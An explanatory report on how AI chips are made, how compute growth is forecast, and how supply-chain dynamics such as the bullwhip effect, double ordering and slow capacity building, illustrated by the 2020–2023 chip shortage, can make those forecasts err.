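# Supply chain dynamics as a source of error in AI compute forecasts

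## How AI chips are made and how growth in compute is forecast

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The word can also mean the number of arithmetic operations in a single training run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that this number has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year since 2010 for the most notable AI models. Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate from a rate like this.

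A few companies make the chips behind the growth in AI compute. Their factories take years to build, and customers can change orders much faster than factories can respond. Even if demand rises smoothly, supply could arrive late or in jumps, so growth in AI compute may be less steady and less predictable than a fitted exponential suggests. Assessing this requires knowing how chips are made and what compute forecasts extrapolate.

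### From lithography tool to data center

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. Nvidia designs the best-known ones; Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei design others. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, design takes a year or longer and ends with files that describe the chip's physical layout. Most designers then hand those files to a contract manufacturer.

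AI chip manufacturing depends on ASML, a Dutch company whose EUV tools use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. No other company sells these tools in volume to fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that fabs owned by TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that most of these fabs are in Taiwan. Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI and produces much of the public data on compute. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, uses a separate manufacturing chain.

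Inside the fab, a wafer 300 mm across goes through hundreds of steps. A machine coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography tool shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto the coating. The patterned coating then shields some of the material underneath while an etching step removes the rest. Repeating this cycle builds the transistors first and then the metal wiring above them. Customers receive rectangular pieces cut from the wafer, called dies. Some dies have defects, so output depends on the share of good ones (the yield) as well as on the number of wafers.

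A processor die needs very fast memory next to it to be of much use for AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies and wiring them together vertically. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in one package. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's process for it is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The finished packages go onto circuit boards, which go into servers in data centers. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

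Then the chips need electricity. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and the servers and buildings around it roughly double that. Where the grid cannot deliver enough power, chips sit unused in warehouses.

These links work in series, and the slowest one limits the total. Suppose each chip needs $w$ wafers, $p$ units of packaging capacity and $m$ units of memory, and suppliers can provide $W$, $P$ and $M$ of these in a quarter. Then the number of chips is at most

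$$N = \min\left(\frac{W}{w}, \frac{P}{p}, \frac{M}{m}\right).$$

When memory is short, doubling the number of wafers does not increase the output of AI chips. The input that limits output at a given time is the bottleneck, and it changes over time. In a 2024 study of how far training could scale by 2030, Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. By late 2025, it considered memory perhaps the tightest limit on chip production. When the bottleneck shifts from one input to another, the growth rate of total output can change abruptly, even if every supplier expands at a steady pace.

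Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a database of what goes into AI chips, assumes lags of 8 to 12 weeks between using a component and selling the chip. Expanding capacity takes far longer. Most of the estimates of these longer times below come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), and the figure for a gigawatt site comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

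| Link | Main companies | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools | ASML | 12–18 months from order to delivery |
| Processor wafers | TSMC | About 12 weeks before the chip's sale; about 2 years to upgrade a fab, 4–5 years to build a new one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 8 weeks before the chip's sale |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 8 weeks before the chip's sale |
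| Finished chips, in tens of thousands | Nvidia and other designers | About 6 months from order to delivery |
| Data center | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 1–2 years; about 2.1 years for a gigawatt site |
| Large power plant | Utilities and private developers | 2–3 years |

The time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years across the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

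A chip moves through existing factories within months, but the number of chips those factories can make depends on investments that suppliers made two to five years earlier, when they had to guess at today's demand. Buyers who fear a shortage may also order more than they need, and swings in orders tend to grow with each step up the supply chain (the bullwhip effect).

### New chips, installed stock and the largest training run

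Adding up AI chips requires a common unit, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

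These figures measure chips' specified performance, and useful work can grow at a different rate. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Growth measured in H100-equivalents also looks uneven whenever a new chip generation arrives. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but its shipments doubled in H100-equivalents because the newer chips were more powerful.

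With the unit settled, "AI compute" can still refer to three quantities that grow at different rates.

The *flow* is the compute of the new chips sold in a quarter. Supply-chain trouble appears here first and most visibly.

The *stock* is the installed total, which is uncertain because a sold chip may not yet be running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

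The total stock of AI compute changes much more gradually than quarterly sales. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of everything sold so far. If sales in one quarter reach only half of the expected level, the stock therefore ends the quarter about 10% below its trend. A bad quarter for Nvidia can thus have little effect on world compute. But single sites grow in steps. Epoch AI recorded the largest AI data center at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025.

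The *largest training run* counts operations. Its size is the product of four terms,

$$C = N \times s \times u \times T,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips in the run, $s$ the peak speed of each, $u$ the fraction of that speed achieved in practice and $T$ the duration. For frontier language models $C$ has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth owes nothing to chip supply. Training time alone has lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons to stop at around nine months, a limit that the trend reaches in about 2027.

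Even the largest training runs use a small share of the world's AI compute. As of mid-2026, the largest known run was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took roughly 5×10²⁶ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 30% utilization, that run would occupy about 190,000 H100s for 100 days, or a little over 1% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Developers use much of the rest to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving its products and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

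A developer short of new chips can therefore still enlarge its biggest run for a while by giving it a larger share of the chips it has. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year and chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold, one run would need every AI chip in the world in under ten years. At least one of these growth rates must change, but the lines fitted to past data don't show when.

### Fitting a line and extending it

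The standard forecasting method, trend extrapolation, assumes that compute grows by a constant factor each year. If $K(t)$ is compute at time $t$, then

$$\ln K(t) = a + g\,t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster plots past data, finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared deviations $\varepsilon_t$, and extends it. The slope $g$ gives an annual growth factor of $e^g$ and a doubling time of $\ln 2 / g$.

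In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly AI chip sales, measured in H100-equivalents, had grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Compounding widens that range quickly. Over five years, the central rate implies growth of about 390-fold, the low end about 140-fold and the high end nearly 1,200-fold.

The choice of period matters about as much. In October 2026, using data from 2024 onward, Epoch AI estimated that new capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and the H100 set off a surge in demand. Fitting a single line through both periods gives a growth rate that matches neither.

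The interval itself has two less obvious problems. First, the usual formula for it treats each quarter's deviation from the line as independent of the last one. Shortages persist for several quarters, so a run of low points carries less information than the same number of independent points would, and the true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives. Second, where a company's figures cover half a year or a full year, Epoch AI spreads them evenly over the quarters, which removes any variation between those quarters before the line is fitted. This is why its table shows exactly 125,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in each of the first three quarters of 2024.

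### Three kinds of forecast error

A forecast made this way can fail through a wrong growth rate, a delay, or extra variance around the right rate.

If a forecast assumes the *wrong growth rate*, the gap between forecast and reality widens every year. Suppose a forecaster projects 3.3-fold annual growth, but compute grows 2.5-fold. The forecast is about 30% too high after one year and four times the actual level after five. Compute reaches the level forecast for year five about a year and a half late.

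With a *delay*, the forecast growth rate is right, but the whole curve shifts to a later date. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a six-month delay leaves compute 37% below the forecast at every later date. Real cases can combine a delay with a falling growth rate. In a 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI estimated that a trillion-dollar computing cluster, due around 2030 on OpenAI's growth trend, would slip to about 2035. In that projection, lead times lengthen as clusters get bigger, so the delay keeps growing.

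With *extra variance*, the forecast trend is correct, but actual compute varies around it more than the forecast allows. The forecast is accurate when averaged over several years but unreliable for particular dates, which is a problem for anyone who needs to know how much compute will exist in a given quarter.

During a shortage, variance, a delay and a wrong growth rate look alike, because each puts the latest points below the trend line. Only later data can separate them. If compute climbs back to the old line, the shortfall was variance. If it settles on a parallel line below, the shortage caused a delay, and if it keeps falling further behind, the growth rate was wrong. It can take years to find out which, and meanwhile the forecaster has to decide whether to refit the trend.

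### Why forecasts of AI capability depend on compute

Compute is a main input to forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models installed compute as doubling every six months without interruption, or quadrupling every year. This is about as fast as OpenAI's compute grew in 2024 and 2025 and faster than the world total, which roughly tripled in 2025. In the model, the pace of capability progress equals research productivity times the square root of research compute, so a 10% shortfall in research compute slows progress by only about 5% while it lasts. A temporary swing in deliveries therefore causes little forecast error, but an overestimated growth rate causes much more because its effect accumulates.

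Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie capability to compute more tightly still. They work with the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organization METR: the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete with 50% success. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute too. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute $R$, the growth rate of the horizon $Y$ is proportional to that of compute:

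$$\frac{d \ln Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d \ln R}{dt}.$$

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. In that case, agents that complete one-month tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only compute varies. A single slope relating log compute to log time horizon accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider this decisive, and two families are weak evidence for a projection into the 2030s.

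The weakest assumption is that experiments, not research labor, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a future in which AI systems improve algorithms so fast that progress accelerates on existing hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance compute would not prevent this acceleration. If so, a delayed fab or a memory shortage would affect capability less than Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies, although AI systems that do research would still need chips.

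## How ordering rules and slow factories amplify swings in demand

Orders for chips can swing widely even when demand for computing grows smoothly. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, described the mechanism in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). A shop that sells more than it expected has to replace what it sold and also rebuild its depleted stock, so its order rises by more than its sales did. The wholesaler knows only the shop's order, so it treats the whole increase as new demand, adjusts its own stock and raises its order to the factory by even more.

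Executives at Procter & Gamble called this the bullwhip effect. Babies use diapers at a steady rate, but, as Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) recount in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, distributors' orders for Pampers varied much more than retail sales did, and the company's own orders for materials varied more again. A common measure of the effect is a ratio of variances:

$$B = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{orders placed})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{demand received})}.$$

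A company with $B$ above 1 amplifies swings in demand, and one with $B$ below 1 damps them.

### The beer game

Sterman (1987) tested the mechanism on people in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which *Management Science* published in 1989. Teams of four played a board game in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory send orders up a supply chain and beer down it. Each player paid 50 cents a week for every case in stock and a dollar for every case owed to a customer. Deliveries took several weeks, players could not discuss their plans, and only the retailer saw what customers bought. The only disturbance was a lasting rise in customer demand, from four cases a week to eight, in week 5.

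Every team produced large swings. Factory orders peaked around week 20 at an average of 32 cases a week, while customers bought only eight. The variance of factory orders averaged 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. Stocks ran out and then overshot, and teams spent about ten times what they would have spent using a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games because players had made bookkeeping errors in the rest. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings, so the results probably understate them.

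Sterman then fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions:

$$O_t = \max\left(0,\; \hat D_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\, SL_t)\right).$$

Here $\hat D_t$ is the demand the player expects, $S_t$ is the current stock, $S'$ is a target, and $SL_t$ is the supply line, the goods ordered but not yet delivered. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how fast the player corrects a shortfall, and $\beta$ measures how much of the supply line the player takes into account. A player with $\beta = 0$ ignores orders already placed and keeps ordering more to cover the same shortfall until the first delivery arrives.

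On average, the rule explained 71% of the variance in orders. The best value of $\beta$ was 1, but players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order. One player who counted all of it ran a factory whose distributor's orders jumped to 50 cases a week. The factory damped the swing by raising its own orders only 85% as much.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real companies. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that amplification persisted in the laboratory even when every player knew the distribution of demand. But Fu and Gonzalez, of Carnegie Mellon University, found that players improved significantly with practice, and Sterman doubted that real managers forget what they have ordered. In a market, though, the supply line is spread among competitors who know little about what the others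 have on order. Sterman listed electronic components among the markets where long delays and this lack of knowledge are accompanied by instability.

### Why careful buyers amplify too

Lee and colleagues showed that managers produce the bullwhip effect even when they act sensibly, because they update forecasts, order in batches, respond to price changes, and exaggerate their needs during shortages.

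Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, calculated how much forecast updating adds by itself. Their companion chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*, gives the derivation. A buyer forecasts demand as the average of the last $p$ periods and keeps enough stock, on hand and on order, to cover the lead time of $L$ periods. If demand in the latest period is one unit higher than usual, the average goes up by $1/p$ and the stock target by $L/p$. The buyer orders one unit to replace what it sold and $L/p$ more to reach the new target. When the unusual period drops out of the average $p$ periods later, the order falls by $L/p$. Leaving out safety stock, the order is

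$$q_t = \left(1 + \frac{L}{p}\right) D_{t-1} - \frac{L}{p}\, D_{t-p-1}.$$

If demand in different periods is independent, the variances of the two terms add up to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} \ge 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

The bound is $1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5$ for a lead time of two periods and a four-period average, and $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$ if the lead time is four periods instead. In the second case, if demand is 110 instead of 100 for a single month, the order that month is 120 and the order four months later is 90.

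The proof assumes that demand varies around a constant mean, that the lead time is fixed, that the supplier always delivers in full and that the buyer can return excess stock for free. The bound is exact if the buyer sets its target as a simple multiple of forecast demand, and a lower limit if the target also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. The amplification is smaller when demand moves slowly from one period to the next. The bound of 2.5 falls to about 1.5 when demand in successive periods has a correlation of 0.9.

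Chip demand is growing, which violates the assumption of a constant mean. Chen and colleagues found that a buyer who must also estimate a trend places more variable orders. The extra variance depends on how strongly the buyer revises its growth estimate, and it would appear even if demand had no trend. The formula also holds lead times fixed, but they lengthen in a shortage, so buyers have to cover more weeks of demand just as their forecasts are rising.

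Amplification multiplies along a chain in which each company sees only its own customers' orders. Three stages with $L = 2$ and $p = 4$ have a combined ratio of at least $2.5^3 \approx 15.6$. If all three use the final customers' demand data, their lead times add up to $L = 6$ instead, and the ratio is 8.5. Sharing data roughly halves the variance, but much of it remains because companies still have to forecast.

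Batching concentrates orders into peaks. A company that orders once a month sends its supplier one large order and then nothing for weeks. If many customers run their planning software on the same day, their peaks coincide. Sales staff who must meet a quarterly quota add another peak at the end of the quarter. A developer that orders tens of thousands of chips for one site creates a much larger batch. Prices also shift the timing of orders. Buyers stock up when a product is cheap and then stop ordering until they have used what they bought. They also buy early when they expect a price rise.

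### Double ordering

In a shortage, suppliers often divide their output in proportion to orders, which rewards buyers for ordering more than they need. Suppose ten buyers each need 10 chips and the supplier can make 50. If they all order 10, each receives 5. A buyer that orders 20 while the others order 10 receives $50 \times 20/110$, or about 9. If everyone orders 20, each receives 5 again, and the supplier has orders for 200 chips when real demand is 100.

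If buyers can cancel for free, orders can keep rising past 20, because each buyer can still gain by ordering more than the rest. A supplier that doubles its output to 100 would meet real demand, but its order book would still show a shortage. Once buyers receive what they need, they cancel the rest of their orders. Orders are therefore the least reliable guide to demand during a shortage, when the supplier most needs to decide how much to build. The supplier can weaken the incentive to over-order by requiring deposits or by dividing output according to past purchases, though the latter penalizes customers who are growing quickly.

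Chip buyers have a long record of double ordering. According to Lee and colleagues, fears of a memory chip shortage arose several times in the 1980s, and computer makers responded by placing duplicate orders with several suppliers, buying from the first to deliver and canceling the rest. Buyers behaved similarly in the 2021 shortage. Hewlett-Packard faced the same problem as a seller when it rationed its LaserJet III printer. Orders surged, managers could not tell which were real, and many resellers canceled when the rationing ended. Excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

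Suppliers learn to distrust such orders. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers about 3,000 orders from one large chipmaker to 78 equipment suppliers between 1999 and 2001. The chipmaker sent non-binding forecasts two years or more ahead and usually committed only three to six months before delivery. It confirmed only 53% of the forecast orders. Suppliers that had seen more cancellations delivered later, and the effect was several times stronger during industry booms. The chipmaker also canceled more of its forecast orders with suppliers that had delivered late.

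Terwiesch and colleagues interpret this as tit for tat. But cancellations are an imperfect measure of exaggeration, because chipmakers also cancel when their own demand falls, and the study period runs into the 2001 downturn. The suppliers' caution is easier to establish. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues inferred from behavior that an equipment supplier treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and holding unsold equipment as about three times as costly, which led it to start work late.

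Double ordering can lead a supplier to build too much if it believes the inflated orders, or too little if it discounts orders that reflect real demand, as may have happened with AI chips. Long relationships can encourage honest forecasts, but *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) found that this is more likely when the industry is stable and exaggeration is easy to detect. The AI chip industry is hardly stable, although its buyers and suppliers deal with each other repeatedly.

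### Why equipment makers swing most

Companies that make production equipment face a further source of amplification, which would exist even if nobody held stocks or exaggerated. A factory buys tools for two purposes: to replace those that wear out and to expand. If a fraction $\delta$ of its tools wears out each year and demand for its product grows at rate $g$, its tool orders as a share of its installed stock are

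$$\frac{O}{K} = \delta + g.$$

Suppose tools wear out at 10% a year and growth in chip demand falls from 30% to 15%. Annual tool orders then fall from 40% to 25% of the installed stock, a drop of more than a third. The number of tools ordered falls less from one year to the next, because the stock has grown by 30% in the meantime. A chipmaker that starts with 100 tools orders 40 in the first year and 32.5 in the second, or 19% fewer. The equipment maker's sales therefore fall while its customers' sales are still rising.

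Anderson, Fine and colleagues (1995) made this argument about machine tools in *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain*, a working paper later published in 2000. In their example, a manufacturer that replaces 10% of its machines each year sees a lasting 5% rise in demand. It then has to order 15% of its capacity instead of 10%, so a 5% increase in demand becomes a 50% increase in machine orders. In US data from the 1970s to the early 1990s, GDP generally changed by only 2 or 3% in a year, while machine-tool orders could change by more than 50%. Kallenberg and Fine (1996), in *Analysis and Business Cycles in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry*, report that the gap between peak and trough orders was often more than 100% of average sales.

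Anderson and colleagues also built a simulation of one machine maker and one customer. When they fed it US industrial production from 1960 to 1992, it roughly reproduced the size and timing of the industry's swings without tuning. In a separate run, demand for the customer's product rose 8% and stayed there. The machine maker had too few skilled workers to keep up and did not begin to reduce its backlog until the third year. The need to expand capacity produced about four times as much amplification as inventory adjustments did. This result suggests that the beer game leaves out the larger part of the problem for toolmakers, although one company and one customer are a crude picture of an industry.

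The same arithmetic applies twice in AI. Cloud companies buy chips to expand their stock of compute, and chipmakers buy tools to expand their capacity to make those chips. If the world's stock of AI compute stopped growing, chip sales would fall to the level needed to replace old chips. Fabs would then have far more capacity than AI required, and little reason to buy tools unless other customers used the excess.

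### How building lags produce shortage and surplus

New capacity arrives years after companies decide to build it, and the shortage that prompted the decision continues in the meantime. Companies that respond to the shortage each year can end up building for the same demand several times over.

In a small model of the cycle, demand for chips jumps from 100 to 120 in year 1 and stays there. Capacity takes three years to build, and 10% of it wears out each year. Each year the industry orders enough to replace that 10% and close the current gap between capacity and demand, ignoring capacity already under construction.

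| Year | Capacity | Surplus or shortage | New capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −20 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | −20 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | −20 | 30 |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 138 | +18 | 0 |
| 6 | 154 | +34 | 0 |
| 7 | 151 | +31 | 0 |
| 8 | 136 | +16 | 0 |
| 9 | 122 | +2 | 10 |
| 10 | 110 | −10 | 21 |
| 11 | 99 | −21 | 31 |
| 12 | 99 | −21 | 31 |

The industry orders the missing 20 units three times. Capacity meets demand in year 4 and then keeps rising, because the orders from years 2 and 3 are still arriving. Companies stop building, wear reduces capacity, and by the time they order again it is too late to prevent a second shortage. Demand stays the same from year 1 onward, but capacity grows by 54% from year 1 to year 6 and then shrinks by 36% by year 11. A growth rate fitted to either period would not reflect the trend in demand.

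If the industry counted the capacity under construction, it would order 30 units in year 1 and 12 in each later year. Capacity would reach 120 in year 4 and stay there. The building lag makes the three-year shortage unavoidable, but the ordering rule causes the surplus and the second shortage.

The model is an extreme case, because no company ignores its own half-built fab. But a company may misjudge how much its rivals are building. If three chipmakers each see a shortage of 20 and each build 20 to capture it, the industry adds 60. Public announcements of new fabs reduce this risk but don't remove it, because companies also delay and cancel projects. Growing demand would absorb a surplus faster than in the table. A long lag makes a surplus larger, because companies have more time to commit to new projects before the first ones open.

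The risk of overbuilding is greatest where several companies compete to supply the same product. A sole supplier knows all the industry's construction plans and can avoid building duplicate capacity, but it still has to guess demand several years ahead.

### What company data show

These theories predict that variance increases from shops to factories to toolmakers, but the evidence from whole industries is weaker than they suggest. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of production with that of sales in US industries. Wholesalers amplified swings in demand, but most retail and manufacturing industries did not, and manufacturers did not face much more volatile demand than retailers. Industries with strongly seasonal demand tended to smooth production, for example by producing ahead of a holiday peak. Of the 75 industries, 39 amplified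 swings in demand in the raw data and 61 did after seasonal adjustment.

*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) measured amplification in individual companies, using quarterly accounts from more than 4,000 US firms from 1974 to 2008. About two-thirds of them amplified swings in demand. The average firm's orders had a variance 15.8% higher than its demand, a ratio of about 1.16, which is far below the ratios of 2.5 and 5 in the textbook formula. The increase varied widely between firms. It averaged about 29% among makers of electronic equipment and reached 64% at Teradyne, which makes machines that test chips. These figures probably understate the effect, because the study used production as a stand-in for orders, and company totals hide swings in individual products that offset each other.

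As Bray and Mendelson grouped firms into broader industries, average amplification fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, then to 1.2%, and finally below zero. Surprises that hit single firms cancel out in the total, but seasonal smoothing remains because firms in an industry share the same seasons. This largely reconciles their result with that of Cachon and colleagues.

Compute forecasts usually concern the world total, so it matters whether swings in different companies' orders cancel out. If one cloud company's orders surge while another's slump, total chip demand may stay smooth. But a handful of companies buy most AI chips, and they respond to the same news about AI, so their swings are less likely to cancel than those of thousands of unrelated firms.

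*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* linked data from 1976 to 2009 on 5,494 American buyers and suppliers. Variance was 90% higher at the supplier than at the buyer. This is much more than Bray and Mendelson's average, but it compares demand at two companies, and the supplier's other customers also contribute to its variance. Both studies support the view that amplification is common. Neither measured the lag between ordering a fab and using it, which could cause the largest errors in chip supply.

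### When supply chains damp demand

Lee and colleagues derived strict conditions under which the bullwhip effect does not occur, and Anderson and colleagues list them. Demand must have a stable distribution that everyone knows, suppliers must deliver every order on time and in full, buyers must review stocks and reorder every period, and prices must not change. The AI chip market fails at least the first two. A company can still damp some of the swings in demand it receives without meeting all of them, and several features of chip supply favor this.

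Amplification depends partly on how predictable demand is. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm never amplifies a change it learns of far enough in advance, because it can spread the extra production over earlier periods. In their data, surprises with less than a quarter's notice caused about half of the amplification. A cloud company therefore causes less amplification if it gives suppliers firm plans well ahead than if it revises its plans often.

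In the same model, firms smooth production when idle or overstretched capacity is expensive relative to holding the wrong amount of stock. Leaving a fab idle is very expensive, so its owner has good reason to keep output steady and let stocks or delivery times vary with demand.

Buyers can also dampen these swings by planning further ahead. In the simulation by Anderson and colleagues, a customer that based its machine orders on a longer forecast horizon passed much less volatility to the toolmaker. Changing the toolmaker's own forecasting rule did little to steady its production. Contracts that commit a buyer for several years should have a similar effect if the buyer cannot easily cancel.

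Finally, a backlog shields deliveries from swings in orders. Machine-tool makers traditionally let unfilled orders pile up in good years and worked through them in bad ones. A supplier with a year of firm orders ships at full capacity whether new orders rise or fall by 30%, so swings in orders during a shortage may not change the number of chips delivered. American toolmakers lost this protection in the 1970s and 1980s, when foreign competitors won their customers by delivering faster. TSMC and ASML have few rivals that could do the same, so their deliveries can track capacity for as long as the backlog lasts.

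## The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 and the surplus that followed

After the Covid-19 pandemic began, the chip industry went from shortage to surplus in about three years, and forecasters failed to predict either. The shortage was worst for cheap chips made on old processes, so it is an imperfect guide to AI chips. But it left a detailed record of how orders, lead times and forecasts change when supply is tight.

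### From canceled orders to rationing

In early 2020 carmakers expected sales to collapse and sharply cut their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to makers of computers and other electronics, which people were buying more of because they now worked and studied at home. Car production recovered sooner than the industry had planned for. According to the Chicago Fed's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022), US car output returned to its 2019 level by July 2020, but supply problems began to cut it again in November. It did not reach that level again until August 2022.

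Carmakers could not quickly regain their place in the queue for chips. Production alone takes up to six months, according to *True Demand Framework for Demand and Inventory Transparency within Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2025), by Ulrich, Mester and colleagues at the chipmakers Infineon and NXP. Carmakers also had little influence over TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer. TSMC made about 70% of the microprocessors for vehicles' electronic control units but got only 3% of its revenue from the car industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021). The same report puts the loss of production in North America at 2.3 million vehicles in 2021.

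Other buyers were stockpiling chips. Gad Allon's *Ration(alizing) the Chip Shortage* cites industry executives who blamed Huawei and other Chinese companies for doing so from the summer of 2020, during the trade dispute with the United States. By May 2021 the bullwhip effect had become a popular explanation of the shortage, and Letzing (2021) introduced it on the World Economic Forum's website using Pampers as an example.

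The average time between ordering a chip and receiving it more than doubled during the shortage. Susquehanna Financial Group recorded an average of 12.7 weeks in October 2019, as TechSpot reported, and its average peaked at 27.1 weeks in May 2022, according to *Fast-shrinking chip lead time clouds semiconductor industry's future* (Bae, 2022). Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* uses a different data set, in which waits peaked earlier, in January 2022, at about 36 weeks.

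Longer lead times make a buyer's orders vary more relative to demand. As a rough illustration, the formula of Chen and colleagues can be applied to a buyer who forecasts from the last 26 weeks of demand. The variance of that buyer's orders is at least 2.5 times the variance of demand at a lead time of 12.7 weeks, and at least 5.3 times at 27.1 weeks.

Estimates of the damage to carmakers kept rising. An early forecast, which Allon cites, put lost revenue at about $61 billion. The consulting firm AlixPartners raised its forecast from $110 billion in May 2021 to $210 billion in September, according to Auto Remarketing's *AlixPartners* (2021). It also raised its estimate of lost production in 2021 from 3.9 million vehicles to 7.7 million, or about 8% of the industry's annual production before the pandemic. According to the Chicago Fed, carmakers worldwide built over 35 million fewer vehicles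 from 2020 to 2022 than they would have at 2019 rates, though that total also includes losses from the factory closures of 2020 and shortages of other parts.

### What buyers told the US Commerce Department

In September 2021 the US government asked chip producers and their customers for data on the shortage. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) summarizes more than 150 responses, including those of nearly every major producer. Buyers' median stock of the chips they reported as hardest to get fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021, and median demand for those chips was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019.

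Most of the chips on the list were old designs. Engineers name a manufacturing process by a length in nanometers, and larger numbers mean older processes. The most advanced processes today are about 3 nm. Buyers were short of microcontrollers (small processors that run a single device) made at 40 to 250 nm, analog chips (which manage power and radio signals) at 40 to 800 nm, and optical chips for sensors and switches at 65 to 180 nm.

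Respondents named fab capacity as the main bottleneck, ahead of materials, assembly and packaging. Fabs had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, which is very high for factories that need regular maintenance. Chipmakers responded by spending more on new capacity and equipment. The industry had never spent more than $115 billion on these in a single year, but its trade association expected close to $150 billion in 2021 and more in 2022. Fabs take so long to build that much of this money came too late to relieve the shortage.

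Buyers reported on the products that gave them the most trouble, so the survey's fall from 40 days to five overstates how short of chips they were in general. Participation was also voluntary. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was dissatisfied with a few of the answers and planned to approach the companies that gave them individually (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*).

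### Freeze, fire and neon

Several events disrupted chip production while stocks were low. In February 2021, unusually cold weather in Texas cut power to Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs in Austin. A month later, a fire damaged a factory in Naka, Japan, owned by Renesas, a major supplier of microcontrollers for cars. Taiwan had a long drought, and Covid-19 outbreaks closed plants in China and elsewhere.

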